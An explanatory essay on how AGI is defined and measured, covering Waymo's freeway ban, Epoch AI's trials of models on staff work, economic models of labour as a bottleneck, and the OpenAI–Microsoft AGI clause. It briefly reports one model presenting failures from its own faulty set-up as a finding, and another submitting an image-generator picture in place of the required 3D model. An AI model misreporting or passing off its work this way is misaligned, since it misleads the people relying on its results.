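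A driverless car's mistakes are much more public than those of a model that predicts students' results. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* reports that several had entered a construction closure, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* reports that by the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix.

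Algorithm aversion may have contributed to the reaction, but California also had better reasons. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so its excellent record on city streets is weak evidence of how safe the cars are there. The cars also run the same software, and several of them made the same mistake at a closure. When a human driver misreads a closure, the drivers behind may well get it right. But one software fix can correct every Waymo car at once, which training can't do for human drivers.

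The restriction was also fairly narrow. A week later, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. California had set a separate standard for one part of driving, which is more useful than deciding in general whether AI can drive.

### A comparison that keeps moving

Even if AI stays the same, the humans it has to beat may improve. In their 2025 conversation, Cotra and Narayanan discussed whether AI could run a successful company. Narayanan doubted that this was a fixed ability, because a business succeeds by doing better than its competitors, who could use the same AI. Cotra agreed that the standard would rise, since an AI that started a company by itself would have to compete with people who already used AI to run theirs.

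She took another example from the writer Steve Newman. He had proposed measuring progress towards AGI by the share of real software problems that AI solves instead of humans on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Once AI can solve one kind of problem, programmers will use it on every problem of that kind. The problems left will be those AI can't solve, so the measure could make AI look incompetent however much it improved.

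A definition that requires AI to outperform humans has a related problem if the humans may use AI. A person who can accept the AI's answer whenever it is better should do at least as well as the AI alone, apart from the extra cost, so the AI could match that person but hardly ever do better. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by comparing future AI with professionals as they performed in 2025. That makes its milestone possible to reach, but an employer in 2035 will compare AI with the staff available then.

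### When customers or the law want a person

Some jobs would keep a human even if a machine did every task well. Regulations require two pilots on a large airliner even though the autopilot flies most of the route. Courts need human judges, and many voters would object to a computer program as a legislator. Customers may also pay more for a memoir, a concert or a therapy session because a person is involved.

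People disagree about how much work this protects. In a debate in the newsletter Slow Boring, the journalists Jerusalem Demsas and Timothy Lee argued that AI would change jobs gradually, partly because people value human contact. The newsletter's author replied that many workers are mediocre at dealing with people, and half are below average. Nobody would replace the footballer Lionel Messi with a robot, but most people aren't superstars, and few have jobs where using a machine would break the rules.

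A preference for humans may not protect most jobs. A customer who would like to talk to a person may still choose the machine if it answers at once and costs a tenth as much. But where the law requires a person, price makes no difference until lawmakers change that requirement. A forecast of job losses therefore has to predict changes in the law as well as in AI.

### A trial on real office work

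Most tests of AI use tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI instead tested AI on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of an employee. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI.

The first results came out in October 2026. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't put AI 65 per cent of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, AI could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out.

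Some of the mistakes would have been hard to notice. In one pilot experiment, Astra was testing other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A manager would have had to check the set-up to discover that the finding was false.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports a trial of six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. The best result was in analysing a data centre, where two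 Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor.

The same two models lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many tests into a single scale of general ability. Their scores are roughly equal, so a company choosing between them by index score would have had no reason to prefer either, although Fable was 17 points better at Epoch AI's own work.

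The finding that every model failed every task should be interpreted with care, because Epoch AI had already removed a task that AI could do. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped chart-making from the trial and partly automated it in its daily work. That makes sense for a test meant to measure future progress, but if testers keep dropping the tasks that AI can do, they will keep finding that no task is automated until AI can do them all.

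The employee standard may also be stricter than it sounds. Hong and colleagues say that a manager would have rejected or revised every AI output, but managers revise a lot of human work too. Ho pointed out that his own articles benefit from many comments by colleagues. The trial also covers one small research organisation, whose work is probably harder to automate than much office work.

Results from freelance work support the same conclusion. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that clients had paid professionals to complete, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. When the index appeared in 2025, the best system completed 2.5 per cent of the projects acceptably. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8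 per cent by July 2026. The success rate rose about sixfold in less than a year, but a client would still reject more than four projects in five.

### Forecasts that come too late or too early

If a forecaster defines AGI as AI that has fully replaced human workers, the forecast depends on the last task in each job, the most cautious regulator and the customers who most want a person to serve them. The forecast date will therefore be late, as in the AI Impacts survey, where respondents expected full automation to take most of a century.

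Much of what matters to workers happens before anyone automates a whole job. In an August 2026 survey by Epoch AI, one in five American workers said that AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. The contractor loses income even though the occupation still exists. Likewise, if AI takes over a fifth of every employee's work in a firm of 100, and the firm wants no additional output, it can cut 20 posts without automating any whole job. The shortage of entry-level office jobs in 2026 may have begun this way, though AI is only one of its possible causes.

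A forecaster who equates AGI with good test results makes the opposite mistake. OpenAI built GDPval, a test of realistic work in many occupations, with help from hundreds of experts. By early February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched human professionals on it. Anyone who concluded that AI could now do those professionals' jobs would have expected employers to replace them soon, but Ho observed that the economic effects were still small.

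Much of the difference comes from how testers choose tasks. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test of professional work. They expect AI that scores higher to be more useful, but conclude that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole digital profession, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. In a real job, someone also has to work out what the client wants, find the relevant documents and notice when the instructions no longer make sense.

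According to Ho, forecasters arrive at early dates by treating a job as a single activity and predicting when AI will be able to do it. This leaves out the tasks that become important once AI has taken over that activity. People who forecast when AI will fully replace workers tend to know about these tasks, but they may forget how many workers an employer can do without before AI can do them.

### Definitions that most humans would fail

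A LessWrong post called *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* makes a different complaint about high standards. If AI must be able to do anything a human can do at a computer, it has to match Einstein at physics and the best people in every other field, because some humans are geniuses. No individual can do that, even though the requirement sounds like ordinary human ability. The post accuses people who use such definitions of calling AGI a human-level milestone and then declaring it far away because AI fails a test that nearly all humans would fail too.

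The post proposes using "AGI" for AI that can reason about new problems as well as an average person, or do what an average person can do on a computer. AI that matched the best humans at everything would be called superintelligence. The post argues that with this lower threshold, the public would notice how fast AI is improving, instead of hearing "it's not AGI" until the effects are overwhelming.

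One commenter rejected the proposal, arguing that people's hopes and fears about AGI are not based on what an average person can do. The commenter said that people with unusual abilities produce most of humanity's important achievements, and that warnings about AGI described a system with those abilities. Calling something weaker AGI would therefore confuse readers of those warnings. The post replies that the most serious warnings were usually about superintelligence.

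Another commenter pointed out that an average person does many tasks badly only because they haven't practiced. Most people don't know the rules of chess, yet it would be odd to call an AI general if it couldn't learn to play a decent game. The commenter suggested comparing AI with a median person who has had a month of training, and the post's author accepted a version that allowed whatever training the task requires.

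Whether a definition of AGI should exclude most humans depends on its purpose. A test that almost everyone fails is wrong for judging whether a machine has general intelligence, because people are the standard example of it. But if the question is whether AI will replace lawyers, an employer will compare it with lawyers, and most people would fail that comparison too. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every office occupation. No single person could do that, but the workforce that the AI would replace includes people who meet the standard in each occupation.

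The post's criticism is stronger against definitions that require genius, because an AI could replace ordinary workers without it. Firms already employ lawyers below the 90th percentile. An AI as good as a typical lawyer, at a much lower price, could take a large part of lawyers' work long before it met the institute's definition or made the Einstein-like discoveries that Hassabis asks for.

### When a high bar makes sense

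The main defence of a high bar is that it often reflects the real cost of errors. Let a be the AI's error rate and h the human's, Lₐ and Lₕ the cost of an error by each, and s the money that AI saves on each task. Replacing the person is worthwhile when:

a × Lₐ < h × Lₕ + s

Suppose that AI saves $20 per task, a human makes an error once in 1,000 tasks, and an error costs $10,000 whoever makes it. Human errors then cost an average of $10 per task, so AI is worth using if its errors cost less than $30 per task, which means it must err in less than 0.3 per cent of tasks. If an error costs only $50, AI is worth using even if it errs in about 40 per cent of tasks. Ho came close to a costly error when he let an AI agent transfer his article. At one point, the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent garbled footnotes to more than 10,000 subscribers.

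In the $10,000 example, AI could make almost three times as many errors as the human and still be worth using. So the high cost of errors isn't enough reason to demand that machines be safer than people. That demand makes sense if an AI error costs more than the same error by a human. If it costs five times as much, the highest error rate at which AI is still worth using falls to 0.06 per cent, below the human's 0.1 per cent. An AI error might well cost more because the same fault recurs across thousands of cases before anyone notices, as the several cars that entered one closure suggest, or because the result looks right and nobody checks it.

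One of the freelance projects called for a three-dimensional model of a bathroom and a realistic picture made from it. GPT-5.5 handed in a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The three-dimensional model it built was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work and found out later that the design was useless. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would, but the Center concluded that human judges were still necessary. Because work can look right and still be useless, it is reasonable for an employer to refuse to rely on test scores alone.

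But a high bar also does harm, most visibly in driving. On Waymo's figures, human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do on the same kinds of city street. A city that kept driverless cars out until they were 100 times as safe as people would therefore have roughly 300 more injury crashes for every 100 million miles that people drove instead. Waymo's comparison includes no human driving on freeways, so it can't be used to estimate how many injury crashes California's freeway restriction causes, if any.

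## Does AGI mark the point where human labour stops being the bottleneck?

An employer can do without many workers long before AI can do every task in their jobs. Some economists nevertheless think automating the last essential task matters. As long as any essential task needs people, the supply of labour limits how much an economy can produce, however many machines it has. Once none does, the economy can grow by building more machines, and wages are determined differently. If AGI means AI that can do all the work people do, it marks that change. This is the best argument for taking the term seriously.

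### The economic argument

In Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, compares AGI to the Industrial Revolution. He explained that the Industrial Revolution turned an economy based mainly on land into one based mainly on labour. Labour has been the limiting factor ever since, because firms can order more machines but can't expand the supply of workers on demand. Business people often say they could produce more if they could find more workers, and Korinek thinks the same is true of whole economies. With AGI and capable robots, machines could do essentially everything a worker does, so every additional machine would make the economy bigger.

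Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds this idea into his definition of AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of economically valuable work. If half of us stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but after AGI "we would not be missed". Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their response, *Discussion*, commend him for defining AGI in economic terms, which allows more rigorous debate about its effects.

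Other economists associated with the argument are more cautious. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's 2023 review, among other works, for the possibility of explosive growth once AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Philip Trammell of Stanford University and Korinek proved that in a mathematical model, growth can become explosive once automation has gone far enough. But Trammell said on Epoch AI's podcast that models based on the fraction of tasks automated, though sometimes insightful, now seem less useful to him than they once did.

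### A simple model of tasks

Suppose an economy has ten tasks and 100 workers, ten on each task. Machines then take over nine of the tasks and do as much of them as anyone wants. All 100 workers can move to the tenth task and do ten times as much of it. If the economy needs the tasks in fixed proportions, output can rise tenfold but no further.

Real economies are more flexible, because people can partly make up for a shortage of one thing by using more of another. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, e. When e is near 0, the proportions are almost fixed. When e is between 0 and 1, people can adjust the proportions, but every task remains essential. If e were 1 or more, doing an unlimited amount of a single task would be enough to make output unlimited.

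With n equally important tasks, output is:

Y = [(y₁^((e−1)/e) + … + yₙ^((e−1)/e)) / n]^(e/(e−1))

Here y₁ to yₙ are the amounts of each task. Let workers do one unit of every task at first, so that Y is 1. Machines then supply an unlimited amount of a share s of the tasks. Because e is below 1, the exponent (e−1)/e is negative, and a task in unlimited supply adds nothing to the sum. The workers all move to the remaining tasks, so they do 1/(1 − s) units of each. This gives:

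Y = [(1 − s) × (1/(1 − s))^((e−1)/e)]^(e/(e−1)) = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−e))

The result is the highest output the economy can reach, as a multiple of its output before automation.

| Share of tasks automated | e near 0 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| 90%, with displaced workers idle | 1 | 2.7 | 10 |

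As long as some tasks are left to people, however small their share, human labour limits output. Only automating the last task removes that limit, and output then depends on how many machines the economy can build and run.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive the same expression for the highest wage workers could earn at each level of automation. It also appears in Jones and Tonetti's work as the boost automation gives labour by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. They set e at 0.3 and cite another economist's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between labour and capital (machines, buildings and other equipment).

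The table's last row shows how much the gains from automation depend on workers changing jobs. If people whose tasks are automated never find other work, the remaining tasks get no extra labour. The exponent in the formula then shrinks in magnitude from −1/(1−e) to −e/(1−e). If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, the economy gains nothing even when 90 per cent of them are automated.

### Wages until the last task, and after it

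In the simple model, workers receive all of the economy's income even when they do only 1 per cent of the tasks. Because machines supply the other 99 per cent without limit, competition drives the price of those tasks to zero, and customers spend their money on the tasks that still need people. Once machines can do the last task too, no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work.

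Economists call a milder version of this effect Baumol's cost disease. As factories and farms have become much more productive, their goods have become cheaper, and people spend more of their income on services where productivity is harder to raise. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) simulates an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks every year. The share of tasks automated approaches 100 per cent, but labour still earns about two-thirds of income, roughly what it earns now.

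Labour's share holds up until the very last task only if machines are plentiful enough. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines are limited, and automation spreads them over more and more tasks while it crowds workers into fewer and fewer. Let K be the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in units that can do the same amount of work. Labour stays scarce only while:

K/L > s/(1 − s)

This means each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour. Past that point, it becomes worthwhile to move some workers back to tasks that machines can also do. Those workers then compete with machines and earn no more than it costs to use a machine for the same work.

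In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and e is 0.2. Wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent. Their formula implies that labour's share of income drops from 78 per cent to 9 per cent while automation advances only from 83 to 91 per cent of tasks. This fall is as abrupt as in the simple model, but it happens while nearly a tenth of tasks still require people.

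They also simulated four paths for the economy, with e at 0.5:

| Scenario | Automation | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never complete | About 2% a year | Rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | Complete after 20 years | 18% a year in the long run | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete after five years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about three years |
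| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, with a long tail that machines can't do | Rises with automation and capital | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

With the parameters chosen for the model, full automation leaves wages at a little over a third of their starting level, in an economy growing by 18 per cent a year. Nobody in the model is poor, because a single household represents everyone and owns all the capital. In a real country, the outcome for people who own no capital would depend on how far governments shared the gains.

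Restrepo seems more optimistic. He argues that once AI can do a job, the worker's wage equals the value of the computing power the worker saves. If an hour of legal work requires computing that could otherwise produce $40 of output, a lawyer can still earn $40 an hour. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare this to humans trading with ants, which are weak but still useful because humans have other things to do. In Restrepo's model, wages stop rising with output and labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows, but total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level.

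In his proof, he imagines a zone without AGI where a group of workers keeps producing exactly as before. If they could produce more there than they earn outside, moving them into the zone would raise total output. That is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources as well as it can, so wages outside must be at least as high as what the workers could produce in the zone.

The two models disagree less than they appear to, because their starting points differ. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no computing power and no other machines, so his theorem guarantees workers only what they could produce by themselves. Korinek and Suh's workers start with plenty of machines to work with, and full automation returns their wages to the level of an economy with no automation. A present-day worker, who produces far more with a truck or a computer than without one, could therefore lose much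 more than the theorem suggests. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other resources are scarce, although he expects AGI to help expand their supply.

### Large effects before the last task

The same formula supports the view that the AGI threshold distracts from what comes before it. With fixed proportions, the least favourable case for automation, output could still rise as much as tenfold when people have a tenth of the tasks left. At ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year, a tenfold rise takes about 116 years. Korinek estimates that the Industrial Revolution made people about 20 times richer on average. In the fixed-proportions case, automating 95 per cent of tasks could match that before the economy reached AGI and with labour still the bottleneck.

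These figures are upper limits, and they depend on unlimited machines and on workers who can change jobs. But they show that an economy can change radically without crossing the threshold. Similarly, Coey (2025) argues that cost disease can make total growth stagnate even while AI transforms broad sectors of the economy and greatly raises living standards. For most purposes, he argues, how productive each sector becomes matters more than whether cost disease holds back the total.

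As Cotra pointed out, AI could cause a disaster long before it takes over every job. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that the tasks that hold back total output, which he calls weak links, delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward its risks. An AI that is superhuman only at writing software can't make the whole economy boom, but someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, and damage to one essential link is enough to stop everything that depends on it.

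### How quickly the bottleneck could disappear

The history of computing is a good reason to take weak links seriously. A desktop machine now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the American economy has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks whether anyone who had known in 1970 how much computing power would increase would have predicted so little change in economic growth.

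Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. They compared the actual American economy with a hypothetical one in which machines kept improving at the tasks they already did in 1950 but took on no new ones. In the hypothetical economy, at least 87 per cent of the private business sector's productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines for the same tasks soon stop helping, because the tasks that people still do limit output. If the measurement is right, this strongly supports the idea that labour is a bottleneck.

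AGI may not mark the point where human labour stops being the bottleneck. To find out which tasks machines had taken over in each period, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated. They themselves call this a heroic measurement. In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If automation had happened at half the speed ChatGPT reported, that figure would fall to 0.1.

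They also calculated the effect of AI becoming infinitely productive at particular kinds of work. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the economy, and unlimited software would raise output by about 2 per cent when e is 0.5 and by less when e is 0.3. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they took to be a third of the economy, would raise output by slightly less than a fifth when e is 0.3. Both calculations assume that displaced workers stay idle. In the simple task model, with e still at 0.3, automating a third of tasks raises output by at most 19 per cent if those workers do nothing, but by 78 per cent if they all move to other tasks. The assumption about workers therefore affects the result more than the assumption about how productive AI becomes.

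Jones and Tonetti's projections assume that automation speeds up research, which produces better machines and more automation. Their March 2026 version, whose numbers they describe as preliminary, uses two calibrations. If machines continue to improve at the rate they have in private business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

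In the slower calibration, the economy follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3 per cent of them. A forecaster who accepts this calibration can predict incomes in 2060 without knowing whether AGI will ever arrive. In the faster calibration, whether machines eventually do every task determines whether growth explodes within about 35 years. The threshold is therefore useful to forecasters only if automation is fast enough to reach it soon.

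Critics doubt that even the faster version is fast enough. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a later presentation of the work, in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in the quickest scenario. It predicts growth of at least 30 per cent, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks most of the disagreement comes from how seriously economists take weak links. The two sides also disagree about when automation will happen. If AI could do every task by 2035, the strength of the weak links would affect growth for only the nine years before then.

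Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) lets people try out such assumptions in an online simulation. In the simulation, investment buys computing power, which automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment. Labour gradually becomes something an economy can accumulate, much as it accumulates factories. Users can assume that displaced workers either move freely to other tasks or leave the workforce for good.

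*GATE* also makes rapid expansion expensive. To add an amount I to a capital stock K in a year, the economy has to spend:

I + aI²/(2K)

The parameter a is roughly the number of years in which an economy can double its capital without serious strain. If a were five, new capital would cost 1.5 times its normal price when the economy added 20 per cent to its stock in a year, and 3.5 times the normal price when it doubled the stock in a year. These rising costs would limit how fast even an economy that no longer needed workers could grow.

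The simulation can't show whether full automation will happen, because it assumes that enough computing power will bring it about. Its standard version may also overstate how quickly automation happens, because a planner makes all the investments in society's interest. Private companies would invest less in research, because competitors share in the benefits. But *GATE* also leaves out research by AI into anything other than computing, and such research could make growth faster.

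### What would limit output after labour

An economy that no longer needs workers still needs computing power, energy, land and minerals. People can build more chips and power stations, but they can't produce more land or more of a rare mineral. Korinek and Suh extend their model to include a resource in fixed supply, M. After full automation, output becomes:

Y = A(K + L)^α × M^(1−α)

A is the level of technology, and α is the share of income that goes to capital and labour together. If α is 0.9, doubling the machines and workers raises output by about 87 per cent. Each further doubling raises output by the same percentage but costs twice as much as the last, so unless technology improves, investors eventually stop building machines and growth ends.

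The fixed resource makes the outlook worse for workers. When it receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even with an endless supply of tasks that machines can't do. Labour can therefore stop being the bottleneck without rapid economic growth, leaving workers with low wages and few gains to share.

Research could overcome some of these limits. Korinek and Suh say that if AI also does the research, technology can improve quickly enough to raise wages again and make growth explosive. They expect the effect of fixed resources to eventually outweigh that of faster technological progress, but they leave it to others to model the two together.

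Restrepo finds no explosion even when AI does all the science. If computing power grows at rate g, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, the economy's growth rate settles at:

g × (1 + 1/β)

If computing power grew by 20 per cent a year and β were 2, output would grow by a steady 30 per cent a year. This differs from the explosive models mostly because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, while Aghion and colleagues and Korinek and Suh let a richer economy invest more in the machines that do its research. If companies can turn extra income into extra computing power without delay, Restrepo's limit is too low.

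Experiments and time may be harder to obtain. Trammell gives the example of engineers improving an assembly line. More engineers make faster progress, but even an infinite number could achieve only so much in five minutes. He adds that a bottleneck that the models leave out can also be a reason to expect faster growth. For instance, human researchers are slow to share what they know. If that has been holding science back, AI systems that work together more closely could remove the bottleneck.

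Matthew Barnett could reasonably cite any of these limits as his reason for doubting that human-level AI would bring growth of 30 per cent a year. They weaken the prediction of explosive growth much more than the claim that labour would lose its special role. For example, a shortage of copper after AGI would raise the price of copper but not wages.

### Physical work and the price of computing

The economic argument requires machines that can do physical work, but many definitions of AGI don't. Korinek estimates that purely cognitive work makes up only 10 to 20 per cent of the economy, because most jobs involve some contact with the physical world. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

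If AI could do everything in the cognitive fifth of the economy and nothing else, output could rise to at most 1.25 times its starting level with fixed proportions, or about 1.6 times with e at 0.5. If half of all tasks are cognitive, the limits are two and four times the starting level. These gains are large, but labour would still be the bottleneck. So a system could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which covers only non-physical work, or score 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, without causing the change that makes AGI important to economists. Gubrud's original definition, which included mines and factories, fits the economists' argument better than most later definitions.

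AI that could do all cognitive work might design good robots quickly. Companies would still have to build them, and human labour would remain the bottleneck until they had built enough.

Cost could also keep human labour the bottleneck after AGI arrives. Restrepo stresses that AGI makes it possible to automate all work, but not necessarily worthwhile. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and uses a 2023 estimate of about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. If AI needed as much computing as a brain does, those computers could have replaced between 1,000 and 100,000 people. AI may need far less computing than a brain for most jobs, and the world has added many chips since 2023, but a company could still discover how to automate every job long before anyone could afford to do it.

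The Forecasting Research Institute's definition allows AI to cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. An employer would have no reason to replace staff at that price unless the AI did much better work. AGI could therefore arrive when the panel forecasts while most office workers still have their jobs.

Whether anyone would notice a turning point also depends on which comes last, the methods for automating work or the computing power to run them. If the methods come first and computing power is scarce, Restrepo finds a smooth transition. Employers first automate the tasks that need the least computing, workers move gradually to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and the methods come last, employers automate each task as soon as someone works out how. Workers whose skills are still needed can earn a large premium for a time, then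 lose it suddenly once AI can do every task they can. The sharp break that "AGI" suggests would occur mainly in this second kind of transition, and it would come at different times for plumbers and accountants.

### Work that people want from other people

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society keeps for humans although machines could do it. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages can keep rising even after machines can do every job.

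They also consider a government that reserves tasks for people in order to raise wages. In their 20-year AGI scenario, the government would not need to start holding back automation until year 14. From then on wages grow steadily instead of collapsing, but the economy gives up more output every year, and eventually almost all of what it could have produced. This happens because they treat every task as essential, so a reserved task limits everything else, like the tenth task in the simple model.

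Restrepo thinks much human work is not essential in this way. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, which people value but without which the economy could still grow. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and the writing of academic economists. People might keep these jobs indefinitely, but their pay would not keep rising, because it would stay below the cost of automating the work.

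Such jobs would preserve the labour bottleneck if people insisted on human judges and carers however expensive they became. A growing part of people's income would then go to those workers, and labour would continue to limit what people could have. If people instead accepted fewer human services in exchange for more of everything else, the bottleneck would disappear even though many people would still have jobs. We can't tell from today's spending which they would choose, because nobody has yet had to choose between a human and an equally good machine for most of these services.

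### A threshold for economies

Testing GPT-6 Astra or any other AI model could not establish whether labour had stopped being the bottleneck, because that depends on every task in an economy, the price of computing power and the amount of capital. In Korinek and Suh's economic model, labour stops being scarce when machines can do 50 per cent of tasks if capital and labour are equally plentiful, and 91 per cent if there is ten times as much capital as labour. Two countries with access to the same AI could therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold, and the country with less capital relative to labour would cross it first.

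Official statistics would give little warning that labour was about to stop being the bottleneck. Labour's share of income stays near two-thirds in Aghion and colleagues' simulation even as automation approaches 100 per cent, so a stable share today doesn't mean that the threshold is far away. A sudden fall in wages while output kept growing would be better evidence, but it would come only after the threshold had been crossed. Even then, it might be hard to tell whether labour had permanently stopped being scarce or automation had briefly outpaced investment. Korinek warns in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages can fall because automation is too fast, even if it never becomes complete.

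An economy can also cross the threshold and come back. In Korinek and Suh's scenario with a bout of automation, labour stops being scarce within a few years. It becomes scarce again around year nine, once people have built enough machines to make the tasks that only humans can do valuable again. A law that took effect when wages first collapsed would still be in force after they had begun to recover, unless it included a provision for ending it.

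## What happened when contracts and laws referred to AGI?

From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived. No other agreement has tested AGI as a legal trigger so thoroughly. OpenAI's charter also includes a promise that depends on AGI being near. Lawmakers have mostly chosen other triggers, which are easier to measure but also have faults.

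### A licence that ended at AGI

In 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company, so it decided to license technology to Microsoft, which invested $1 billion. In the announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI offered only "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

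In 2023, OpenAI said that its nonprofit board, which then had six members, would determine when the company had attained AGI under this definition. Such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", according to an OpenAI statement quoted by VentureBeat. Microsoft could keep using earlier technology, but the nonprofit would control the system that mattered most to its mission.

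The definition gave the board little guidance. "Most" work could mean most hours, most occupations or most of what employers pay for. The last reading is especially awkward, because work becomes cheap once machines can do it. A lawyer for Microsoft could have argued that even AI that did nearly every task did almost none of the economically valuable work.

In December 2024, The Information reported that under the companies' 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this financial test as an addition to the original definition and notes that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

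The financial test made commercial sense for Microsoft because it stopped OpenAI from ending the licence before early investors could expect their full return. It was a poor test of intelligence, since profit depends on competition as well as ability. If five companies built equally capable systems and undercut one another's prices, they may all earn less than $100 billion. The test was also less exact than the figure suggests. An accountant can check whether a company has made $100 billion, but the reported wording refers to its systems' ability to make that much, which can only be forecast.

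By 2025, the two companies disagreed about how close AGI was. OODA Loop summarises a report that Altman and other OpenAI executives thought they could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that it was possible. Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft feared a premature declaration, and that people saw OpenAI's power to decide as possible leverage for changing the agreement. OpenAI could benefit from this power without using it, because the threat of a declaration strengthened its position in negotiations as long as nobody could prove whether AGI had arrived.

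### From a panel to a calendar

The companies rewrote the agreement twice in the next six months.

| Terms | Who decides | Test | What changes at AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | OpenAI's board | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's licence does not cover the new system |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | OpenAI's board | Also able to generate about $100 billion in profits | The same |
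| October 2025 | OpenAI declares, then an expert panel verifies | Not announced | Microsoft loses its exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing |

OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The companies also reduced the effects of a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even if they were AGI. It would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Only the revenue share and the exclusive rights still depended on AGI without a fixed end date.

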